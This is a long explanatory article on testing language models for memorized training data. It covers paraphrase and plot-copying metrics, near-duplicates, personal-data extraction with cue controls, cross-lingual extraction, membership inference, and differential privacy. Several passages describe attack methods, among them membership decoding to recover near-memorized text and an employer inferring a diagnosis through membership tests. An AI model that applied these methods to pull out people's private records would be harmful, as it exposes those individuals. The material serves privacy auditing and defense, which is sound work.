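| "As the sun rose, Tess reached the lighthouse in a boat she had taken and found her brother setting fire to the letters from their father." | 20 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
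| "Ivo crossed the bay before breakfast in a skiff he had no right to, and found his sister in the signal tower, feeding their mother's diaries to the stove." | 27 | 0 | 3 | No |
| "Tess rowed home from the lighthouse at dawn and read her father's letters aloud to her brother." | 16 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Edit distance detects the light edit but misses nearly everything else. It scores the last sentence, which has a different plot, as closer to the original than the true paraphrase is. Converting everything to lower case first would remove the difference in capitalization, but a tester can't anticipate every change of format.

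N-gram overlap counts the runs of n words that two texts share. It finds copied fragments even when the model has rearranged them, but a paraphrase can share no runs with the source, and stock phrases cause false alarms when n is small. BLEU, the score that Ippolito and colleagues used, combines runs of several lengths. A related score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

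To measure embedding similarity, a model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This should catch the paraphrase, but it would probably also flag the last sentence, which has the same people, lighthouse and letters. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that a method for suppressing exact copies in the open model Pythia 2.8B raised the share of outputs that were similar in meaning (a cosine above 0.8) but not exact copies from 30.7% to 35.6%. Part of that rise may be due to reclassification, because an exact copy with one word changed moves into this group. A high cosine alone also can't show that the model learned the content from the document.

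A human or model judge can assess all five outputs if the question is clear enough. "Is this the same scene?" and "Is this the same wording?" have different answers for Ivo's story, so a tester has to publish the question along with the score. Automated scores can correlate fairly well with human ratings. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier story-comparison method with correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 for plot and character. These correlations show that the method ranks stories much as people do, but they don't establish what score should count as copying.

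Matching events and characters is the best way to detect a paraphrased story. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of how language models handle Urdu, a judge model reduces the original story to four to eight plot steps without names. It then checks what fraction of those steps recur in the same causal order, and scores theme and resolution separately. A story counts as memorized if it passes at least two of three thresholds (0.60 for plot, 0.70 for theme and 0.80 for resolution). Character overlap is a separate score, so renaming the characters doesn't lower the plot score. The weakness of this method is that many stories share a plot even though neither author copied the other. The problem is worse for news, because two independent reports of the same fire will contain the same events. According to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), though, such overlap is typically not a concern in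 news articles, because copyright generally doesn't protect the underlying facts.

### Copied plots and characters

*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind. It measured literal copying by giving models 200 words from one of 16 novels and comparing the next 50 words they wrote with the original. A ROUGE-L score above 0.8 counted as a copy. For non-literal copying, GPT-4 turned study-guide summaries of 118 novels into lists of about 20 events each. The tested model received the beginning of a story based on one event and was told to write an original story. A smaller model then checked which of the listed events appeared in the result, with a threshold of five. The threshold for characters was three, excluding names already in the prompt.

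| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The MemFree filter removed 94% of the literal copying by Llama 3 70B but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. A developer who tested only for literal copying would have concluded that the filter had solved the problem. Chat training reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3. In Mixtral 8x7B, it cut literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1%, but event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%.

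The columns can't be compared with one another, because they use different books, prompts and thresholds. The event figures are also rough, since only 68% of the events that the smaller model flagged were really in the story when people checked a sample. The main results include no novels that the models had never seen, so they don't measure how often a story matches five events by coincidence. However, Llama 2 7B wrote comparably fluent stories and reached the event threshold only 0.2% of the time, so coincidence alone is unlikely to explain the 6.9% for Llama 3 70B.

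Evidence on newer models is thinner. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tried to extract novels from commercial models and reports that the text that didn't count as extraction often repeated the book's plot elements, themes and character names. This observation comes from reading the outputs, without a rate, and concerns prompts designed to bring out a particular book. *StoryScope* (2026) compared ordinary stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with matching human stories. Only 0.4% to 1.2% shared a run of 13 words beyond what shuffled pairs would predict, and at most 0.3% were near-verbatim. These low rates are reassuring about wording, but neither test would flag a story like Ivo's. In *ParaPO* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model not to repeat its training text reduced literal copying on CopyBench but had only a limited effect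 on the copying of events and characters, a result similar to MemFree's.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

Paraphrase matters in training data as well as in model output. Models memorize repeated text more readily, so developers usually delete duplicates before training. A common method removes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether near-duplicates have the same effect on memorization as exact duplicates.

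They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each into a book, one unchanged and nine with some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tried to tell the original passages from 100 similar ones that the model had not been trained on. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen trained passage gets a higher memorization score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

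| What the training data contained | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| The original once | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

Nine exact repeats raise the AUC by 0.31 over a single copy. Nine repeats with four changed tokens raise it by 0.28, about 90% as much. The overlapping fragments still have a cumulative effect when about a third of the tokens are replaced.

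If the four changes are spread evenly through the passage, no two versions share a run long enough for the 50-token rule to remove. Such near-duplicates also arise unintentionally. In the Pile, a large public training set, almost 30% of repeated passages had at least one near-duplicate that differed by four tokens or fewer. Maria's clinic might send the same letter to her doctor, her pharmacy and her insurer, each with a different date and reference number. A developer who removes exact repeats could believe that the model is trained on her letter once when it is effectively trained on it three times. Some developers also remove near-duplicate documents, but a method that compares whole documents can miss a passage that recurs inside otherwise different ones.

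The experiment used a small, fine-tuned model, and AUC measures whether someone can detect the passage, which is easier than getting the model to write it. So the results are a reason to search for near-duplicates, but they don't show how much removing them would reduce the text the model leaks to users.

### What planted biographies show

Researchers can use the Hubble models to study the step from text to facts under controlled conditions. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and trained matching versions with extra passages added at random. These passages included book extracts, test questions and invented biographies. Each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller sets used fewer levels), and those assigned 0 served as controls. Because passages were assigned to these groups at random, differences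 between the groups show the effect of inclusion.

Each biography listed details such as a birthplace, university, email address and random identification number. When an attacker already had most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model filled in the rest with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 repetitions in 100 billion tokens of training data. It did much worse when given only a name. It also memorized some kinds of detail better than others, so testing whether a model reveals Maria's email address may not be a good way to predict whether it will reveal her diagnosis.

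The researchers also trained versions on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. These models still produced the personal details. At high repetition, the larger paraphrase-trained model did better on name-only prompts than the model trained on exact copies. This is roughly what one would expect if varied wording teaches the link between a person and a fact, while exact repetition also teaches the surrounding sentence. Rewording people's records before training may therefore not protect them. However, training on paraphrased test questions didn't help the models answer the originals, so the effect isn't universal.

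Training on more data and adding the text earlier both reduced memorization. With the same number of repetitions, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less of the added text than models trained on 100 billion. When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model showed no sign of it, while placing it in the last quarter increased memorization. The Hubble models are small and trained on far less text than commercial ones, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than the repetition counts.

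### When a correct fact is not a leak

In the Hubble experiments the researchers know where each fact came from. With a real person, a correct answer may come from a document about them, but it may also come from hints in the prompt, from another source, or from a guess. The tests by Luo and colleagues, in which most recovered email addresses turned out to resemble their prompts, offer a way to control for hints. They define a cue score

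c = (length of the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with the target) ÷ (length of the target)

and then report the success rate only for targets whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose a prompt gives a clinic's fax number as 555-0142 and the target is its telephone number, 555-0143. The numbers share the first six of their seven digits, so the cue score c is 0.86. A model that copies the fax number and changes the last digit at random will be right about one time in nine. Luo and colleagues found exact matches for telephone numbers only when they allowed cue scores this high. In many of those cases, the prompt already contained nearly all the digits.

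They asked the models for lists of email addresses and telephone numbers without giving any cue about a specific target. About 0.3% of the largest model's output matched real training data. They consider this negligible, and many of the addresses were generic, beginning with "info@" or "service@". The matches still included 2,074 real telephone numbers, although some may be coincidences.

Cue control can discard real memorization and fail to catch strong cues. A model may have memorized an address that resembles its owner's name, but the threshold excludes that case anyway. The score also compares only letters and digits, so it can miss cues that depend on meaning. The longest run shared by the prompt "takes insulin for type 1" and the target "diabetes" is "es", so c is 0.25 and the prompt counts as low-cue, even though it almost reveals the answer. For a diagnosis, a tester needs to measure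 how well people, or a model not trained on the record, can guess the answer from the prompt.

Studies that don't control for cues report much more leakage. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, prompted the open model Pythia 6.9B with up to 80 tokens of the text before each of 483 email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses in its training data. It completed 13.6% of them exactly. The models were about five times as likely to get a telephone number's area code right as the whole number. An area code is easy to guess if the prompt mentions a city such as Dallas, though Subramani and colleagues see a privacy risk in correct area codes because they can show where someone lives. The 13.6% probably includes inferred details as well as memorized ones. It can't be compared directly with the 1% of email addresses that Luo and colleagues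 recovered, because the models and data also differ.

*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning helped a model recover many email addresses that could be inferred from the person's name, but hardly any of the random strings that the researchers had paired with people.

The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the task. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) defines separate games for extracting, reconstructing and inferring personal details. An attacker will almost never produce a whole telephone number by luck, but one who picks at random from ten candidates will be right 10% of the time. In one Hubble test, the model was given a description of a person whose chats it had trained on and had to pick that person's username from ten. It was right at most 34% of the time, well above chance.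 When it instead had to pick the description that fit a username, it did little better than guessing.

### Prompts in other words and other languages

If a model has learned a fact about Maria, it should also be able to state that fact in answer to a different question. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200-token English contexts that preceded Twitter handles, email addresses and telephone numbers on public web pages. The researchers translated the contexts into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and counted how many details the models still produced. A web search for a sample of the translations found no sign that they had existed before.

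| Detail | Model | Correct with the English original | Correct with the best translation | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter handle | Llama 3.2 3B | 548 | 501 | 91.4% |
| Email address | Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 227 | 69.2% |
| Email address | GPT-J 6B | 726 | 121 | 16.7% |
| Telephone number | Llama 3.2 3B | 388 | 111 | 28.6% |
| Telephone number | GPT-J 6B | 495 | 21 | 4.2% |

The shares are ratios of counts, so the 501 handles may not all be among the 548. Llama and Qwen, which were trained on many languages, kept far more than GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English. A privacy test conducted only in English can therefore miss leaks that occur in Italian.

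Paraphrasing the prompts reduced recall more than translating them did. English prompts with the same meaning but different words and sentence order still elicited only about a quarter to a third of the handles and email addresses, and paraphrases in another language elicited about a tenth. Nazare and colleagues conclude that the models' recall depends on closely preserving the original content, which a faithful translation does better than a free paraphrase.

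Cues could explain part of the pattern. A translation leaves names and web domains intact. Handles, which are often built from names, survived best, and telephone numbers survived worst. The main analysis doesn't control for these cues. But a paraphrase should also keep most names, so if names explained the whole pattern, paraphrasing should have succeeded more often.

Some of the failures occur because the model doesn't attempt an answer, so they don't show whether it memorized the fact. With German prompts, Qwen2.5 3B produced eight correct telephone numbers, compared with 35 in French. But only 235 German outputs contained any telephone number, compared with 2,409 French ones, so German had the higher success rate among outputs that contained a number. A tester should therefore record how often the model attempts an answer as well as how often the answer is right.

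### Building a control for a fact

To test whether a model learned Maria's diagnosis from her clinic's letter, a tester can proceed like this:

1. Write down the fact and the answers that will count. "Type 1 diabetes" and "insulin-dependent since childhood" might both count, but "a chronic illness" would not.
2. Write several prompts in different words and languages, starting with her name and town alone. Leave out insulin, glucose and the clinic's name.
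3. Invent comparable people, with similar names and ages and the same town, and ask the same questions about them.
4. Run every prompt the same number of times for Maria and for the invented people, and score all the answers without knowing which is which.
5. Look for other sources of the fact, such as the newspaper profile of her charity run.

The test needs invented people because models sometimes claim to recognize people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did this for 14% to 20% of made-up names. Suppose a model attributes type 1 diabetes to Maria in 40 of 100 runs. If it does the same for invented residents in 35 of 100, the answer mostly reflects the model's general tendency to give that diagnosis. If Maria's rate is higher than that of all 99 invented people, the reasoning behind the conformal test applies. The probability of such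 a result by chance is then at most 1%, provided that the invented people are comparable to Maria.

Real people can serve as controls when their records are too recent for the model to have seen. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used this approach to check whether a model that predicted voters' race from their names was recalling public voter files. The model was right for 84.5% of people who had registered by 2010 and 81.8% of those who first registered in 2025, after its training data ended. The gap is within sampling error, so the model was almost certainly inferring race from names rather than recalling the files.

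Neither kind of control can separate the letter from the newspaper profile, because both documents are about the real Maria. Separating them requires a model trained without the letter. The full version of this comparison needs many models, but *TRAP* (2026) describes one that needs only two. The developer splits the data into two random halves, trains one model on each in the same way, and compares the probabilities the two models assign to the record. The difference is right on average but noisy for any single record. If the profile is in only one half, the comparison mixes the effects of the two documents, so the developer should put the profile in both halves or in neither.

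*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter threshold, which counts a text as memorized only once the model recalls it better than it could by learning from the rest of the data alone. This threshold suits a developer who wants to avoid false accusations of memorization. A privacy officer may prefer the ordinary comparison because it gives an earlier warning.

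A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by adding letters about invented patients to the training data, as the Hubble researchers did. If the developer randomly assigns each patient diabetes, asthma or epilepsy, no cue, newspaper or general medical knowledge can reveal the answer, and any success above one in three comes from the letters. The developer has to plan this test before training begins. It measures how readily the model learns such facts from such letters, but it can't establish whether the model learned Maria's diagnosis.

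## Testing whether a document was in the training data

When a model neither repeats Maria Lind's letter nor states anything from it, a tester can try to determine whether the letter was in the model's training data. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the text it trained on, so an unusually high probability for the letter is evidence that the developer used it. But the tester has to compare that probability with the one the model would have assigned without training on the letter, and most mistakes in this field come from getting this comparison wrong.

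### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game:

1. A developer takes a training set and one more document, and tosses a fair coin.
2. On heads, the developer trains a model with the document. On tails, they train it without.
3. An observer gets the document and some access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

When guessing whether a document was in the training data, an observer who ignores the model is right half the time. Anyone who reliably does better must be getting information from the model. Differential privacy limits how much better any observer can do.

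Training a new language model for every toss costs far too much, so researchers usually train one model and use the coin to decide whether the observer gets a member (a document that was in the training data) or a non-member. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that this version works only if members and non-members come from the same distribution. If a developer put "The quick, brown fox jumps" in front of every training document, an observer could win almost every round without using the model.

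### From raw loss to LiRA

The simplest score is the model's loss on the document, which is low when the model finds the text predictable. For a document of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

The observer guesses "member" if the loss falls below some threshold. However, some documents are harder to predict than others, whether or not the model trained on them. Suppose Maria's letter, which mentions her bees, has a loss of 3.0, and an appointment reminder made of stock phrases has a loss of 1.5. The observer will pick the reminder, even if the model trained on the letter and not on the reminder. Two popular variants try to correct for this without a second model. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with the program zlib, and the other, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens.

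A reference model, meaning a similar model trained on neither text, gives a better correction. If its loss is 3.2 on the letter and 1.5 on the reminder, then the target model's loss is 0.2 lower than expected on the letter and no lower than expected on the reminder.

One reference model can't show how much the loss varies from one training run to the next. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, trains many of them on random halves of a pool of documents, so that about half the models have seen the letter and half haven't. The observer scores the letter with every model and computes

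Λ = (likelihood of the target's loss among models with the letter) ÷ (likelihood among models without it)

Suppose the losses form bell curves centered on 3.0 for models trained with the letter and 3.2 for models trained without it, and the target's loss is 3.05. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, Λ is about 2.7, which is weak evidence. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the same loss gives a Λ of about 55. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls LiRA the gold standard for high-precision inference, but says it can require hundreds of extra models.

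### Counting false alarms

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced LiRA in 2022, also argued for judging attacks by their true-positive rate (the share of members they catch) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members they wrongly flag). To see why a low false-positive rate matters, suppose a tester screens a million documents, 1% of which were in the training data, with a test that catches 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test flags 100 of the 10,000 members and 990 of the 990,000 other documents, so about nine in ten flags are wrong.

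If half of the documents had been members, the same test would have flagged 5,000 members and 500 others. The share of flags that are correct is

r × TPR ÷ (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR)

where r is the share of members among the documents screened, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. A tester who reports only the two rates hasn't said how often an accusation will be right, because that also depends on r.

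AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, is even less informative here because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of the non-members as members.

### Tests that detected dates

Researchers reported excellent results for many early attacks on language models using WikiMIA, a test set that uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. The dates nearly guarantee that the labels are right, but they also make the two groups easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that had no access to the language model and looked only at which words an article contained. It identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far outperforming the best proposed attack on WikiMIA. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*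 reports the same kind of failure on eight published test sets.

Papers still report high scores on WikiMIA. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. With Llama 2 13B, it reports an AUC of 0.996 on a version of WikiMIA and a true-positive rate of 87.9% at 1% false positives. The attack may well detect some real membership signal, but this result can't show that it does, because a classifier can do very well on WikiMIA by detecting a text's date.

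Members and non-members can still differ after the date difference is removed. MIMIR, another common test set, takes both from a single collection and then drops non-members that overlap too much with the training data. This leaves the non-members slightly unusual, and on some splits a word-counting classifier separates them from members with an AUC of 0.86.

### What fairer tests found

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the order of training. Developers shuffle their data first, so the documents before and after any point are alike. The researchers took a copy of a model from partway through training and used the earlier documents as members and the later ones as non-members. They confirmed that classifiers with no access to the model scored about 0.5. They then ran six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and no attack had an AUC significantly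 above 0.5.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on word use and, where they could, on date and quality. They then ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68. Among the attacks that need no labeled examples, one of the simplest, the zlib score, did best. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's 0.18 margin over chance.

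The two results conflict less than they seem. On ordinary pretraining text, the zlib score averaged only 0.59 in OLMo-Detect. Curated math problems, which developers add later in training, were much easier to detect and raised the overall average. The zlib score also improved with model size, from 0.63 at 1 billion parameters to 0.72 at 32 billion, although Shi and colleagues report that attacks in general stopped improving beyond 13 billion.

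Those attacks didn't use purpose-built reference models, so a stronger method might still succeed. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They ran LiRA with 128 reference models against targets of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over its web text. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models weren't consistently easier to attack. Training on the same text repeatedly helped the attack more than increasing model size. For one small model, two passes through half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass through all of it. For another model, ten passes raised the AUC to 0.797.

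Success at this game is weak evidence that a document can be extracted. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Hayes and colleagues then ran the probabilistic extraction test on them, and even the easiest member would have taken about 230,000 tries to extract with 90% confidence.

### One document or a whole collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to playing the original game with a real training run. They repeated the 50-billion-token stage that completes the main training of OLMo 2 1B, after pairing documents by source, length and predictability and choosing one from each pair at random to insert. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had already released a run on the same data in the same order without the insertions. The model from that run served as a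 nearly perfect reference, better than any real attacker could have.

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once. Relative to the reference, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and the average advantage was about 2% per token. An observer who has only one document can't make this comparison, and the AUC for that observer was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 3.8% of members. If 0.2% of the screened documents were members, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that rate would be non-members.

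With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test detected 52% of posts from the question site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Adjusting each score for its token-by-token noise raised the figure for papers to 12.5%. The share of papers detected also rose with the number of copies, from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These last four figures are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

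Testing is difficult partly because training also improves a model's predictions of text it hasn't seen. After training on the inserted papers, the model gave about 4% more probability per token to similar papers that weren't inserted. Inserting a paper added about another 2% for that paper. Comparing a suspected paper with Stack Exchange posts therefore mostly measures how many other papers the model was trained on. When Banaei and colleagues made this comparison with groups of 13 papers that were never in the training data, the test wrongly classified them as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

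With properly matched controls, small effects add up across a collection. The table shows how many pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same run without the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
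| Public version from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Raw loss, with no reference model, had an AUC of 0.519. A publisher with a hundred suitable pairs and only the public version might therefore succeed where an individual author would fail. But Banaei and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as general requirements. They studied one small model, and a publisher rarely has unpublished articles that match the published ones so closely. After the subsequent chat training, 89% of the average effect remained, though the AUC fell to about 0.70.

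### Can a membership test prove anything in court?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a membership inference test can't give a court convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on an ordinary document. To show that an accusation is unlikely to be false, the accuser has to know how often the test would flag the document if the developer had trained the same model without it. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining the model would cost too much even if they did.

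Accusers therefore compare the suspected documents with other text. Text from after the training cutoff differs from them in date, as WikiMIA showed. Text from just before and just after the cutoff is more alike, but the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, and then none of the suspected documents were in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even unpublished drafts, any of which the author could have published, are a flawed comparison, because publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Even if J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" just as likely as "Harry Potter", a model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it had trained on the reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages.

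Their main solution is to plant a random string. Before posting an article, a news site adds a number that it draws at random from a set X and that no reader has any reason to copy. Later, the site ranks all the numbers in X by the probability that the model gives them. If the model never trained on the number, its rank is a matter of pure luck, and

false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ |X|

where |X| is the number of possibilities and the site makes an accusation only if its number ranks in the top k. With nine digits there are a billion possibilities, so a place in the top thousand would happen by chance at most once in a million times. The site needs no second model, because it made the random draw itself and knows the odds.

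This answers the objection only for people who added a number before publishing. The number also has to survive the developer's data cleaning, and the model has to memorize it. A single exposure had little effect in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, so a site would probably do better to repeat the same number across many pages. Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence: a watermark, which is a secret statistical pattern in the text's word choice, and the extraction of a long passage. For works that are already public, only extraction is still available.

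Matched controls are a partial answer. In the OLMo experiment, they support a sound conclusion because a coin flip decided which document went into the training data. A publisher could do the same by randomly holding back half of its finished articles, though the published half might still reach the model through quotations on other sites. Without a random choice, the accuser has to persuade the court that the controls are comparable.

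Developers accused of training on a document would have other defenses. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag close neighbors of a member as members too, and argued that a defendant could use these errors to discredit an auditor. It may also be unclear whether near-duplicates count as the same document, since their overlapping fragments add to one another's effect on the model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could deny a true accusation by forging a training log that appears to show the model being trained without the disputed record.

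### When membership is the secret

None of this matters much to an attacker, who doesn't need to convince a judge. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* reports that Britain's data protection regulator and the US standards agency NIST both list membership inference as a potential breach of confidentiality. The clearest case is a model trained on a diabetes clinic's patient records, since learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

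A positive test multiplies the observer's prior odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Say Maria's employer thinks there is a 2% chance that she attends the clinic. A positive result from a test that detects 3.8% of members with a 1% false-positive rate raises this to about 7%. If the test detects 79% at the same false-positive rate, as with the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, the chance rises to about 62%. These figures are only illustrative because clinical letters differ from scientific papers, but a clinic that trains on a small set of letters several times is probably closer to the second case.

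The employer would need some version of the letter to run the test, and might be able to guess one from the clinic's standard wording plus Maria's name, age and town. Close-neighbor errors, which are a problem for an auditor, could help the employer, because a guess with slightly wrong wording may still get a positive result. They could also mislead the employer, if the positive result comes from the same standard letter about somebody else.

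Learning that a model trained on a popular web page usually reveals little. If an observer is already 95% sure that a model trained on a Wikipedia article, a positive result on the weaker test raises this to about 99%, and the article is public anyway. Membership can still matter, for example if the page contains the questions of an exam that the developer uses to advertise the model.

### Recovering text that the model almost remembers

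Membership signals can also help an attacker extract text. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, start from passages that greedy decoding almost reproduces. They give the model the true text up to each point in a ten-token continuation and count k, the number of places where the next true token isn't the model's first choice. Greedy decoding reproduces the continuation when k is zero. In Pythia 6.9B, k was zero for 10.5% of training passages and one or two for another 18.7%.

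Their method, membership decoding, looks at the 20 most probable tokens at each step and picks the one with the highest value of

2P ÷ (1.5Q + 0.5)

where P is the token's probability in the target model and Q its probability in a small reference model. Suppose that after "Maria Lind takes", the target gives "medication" a probability of 0.5 and "insulin" 0.4, while the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.02. Greedy decoding picks "medication". Membership decoding scores it 0.71 and "insulin" 1.51, and so picks "insulin", the word that the target finds surprisingly likely. The 0.5 in the formula keeps the method from chasing very rare tokens. When Chen and Shokri simply divided P by Q, they recovered almost nothing.

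On Pythia 6.9B, membership decoding recovered an average of 9.1% of the passages in which greedy decoding gets one token wrong, and 0.2% of those in which it gets two wrong. But membership decoding also failed on about 13% of the passages that greedy decoding gets right. The gain is about 0.8% of all passages and the loss is roughly 1.4%, so an attacker who used only membership decoding would probably recover fewer passages than one who used only greedy decoding. An attacker could also run both. Taking ten random samples, or using a small beam search, worked about as well as membership decoding but needed more computation.

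Chen and Shokri scored only training passages, so the model may have guessed some of the recovered ten-token continuations rather than memorized them. The attack also requires the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, so a provider can largely block it by returning only the chosen token.

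## Bounding leakage with differential privacy

A model that passes every test described so far may still fail against a better attack. Differential privacy changes how the developer trains the model so that no attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, can reveal much about any single record. The protection this gives a person depends on what the developer counts as a record.

### Why a useful release always teaches something

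In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the goal that access to a statistical database should not let people learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this goal in general. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height, even if the database has no record of her.

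The general proof uses the same idea:

1. A useful release teaches its readers something they could not have guessed, such as a long list of averages.
2. Someone who knows the data turns those averages into a string of random-looking bits, and uses it to scramble a secret about one person.
3. They give the attacker only the scrambled secret, which reveals nothing by itself.
4. The attacker reads the release, rebuilds the string and unscrambles the secret.

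Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is arguably contrived. But the proof applies to any useful release, so a workable definition has to guarantee less than Dalenius wanted.

Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from a person's participation, compared with running the same procedure without their record. Dwork (2011) illustrates this in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* with a study that finds smoking causes cancer, which raises the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker. Her premiums go up whether or not her record was in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation.

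### The definition as a limit on a membership test

A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from random choices during training. A smaller ε means the two training sets lead to more similar results. The limit also covers anything people later do with the model, such as prompting it or publishing its weights. If models trained without Maria Lind's letter would attribute type 1 diabetes to her in 1% of answers, training with the letter at ε = 2 can raise this to at most about 7.4%, however the question is worded.

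For membership inference, the definition puts a ceiling on the true-positive rate (TPR) at any given false-positive rate (FPR), as *That which we call private* (2019) sets out:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

In a related result, *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) shows that if δ is zero, an observer who starts with even odds is right at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) of the time.

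| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest accuracy from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

If Maria's employer thinks there is a 2% chance that she attends the clinic, a positive test on a model with ε = 2 can raise this to at most about 13%. With ε = 8, it could reach 98%.

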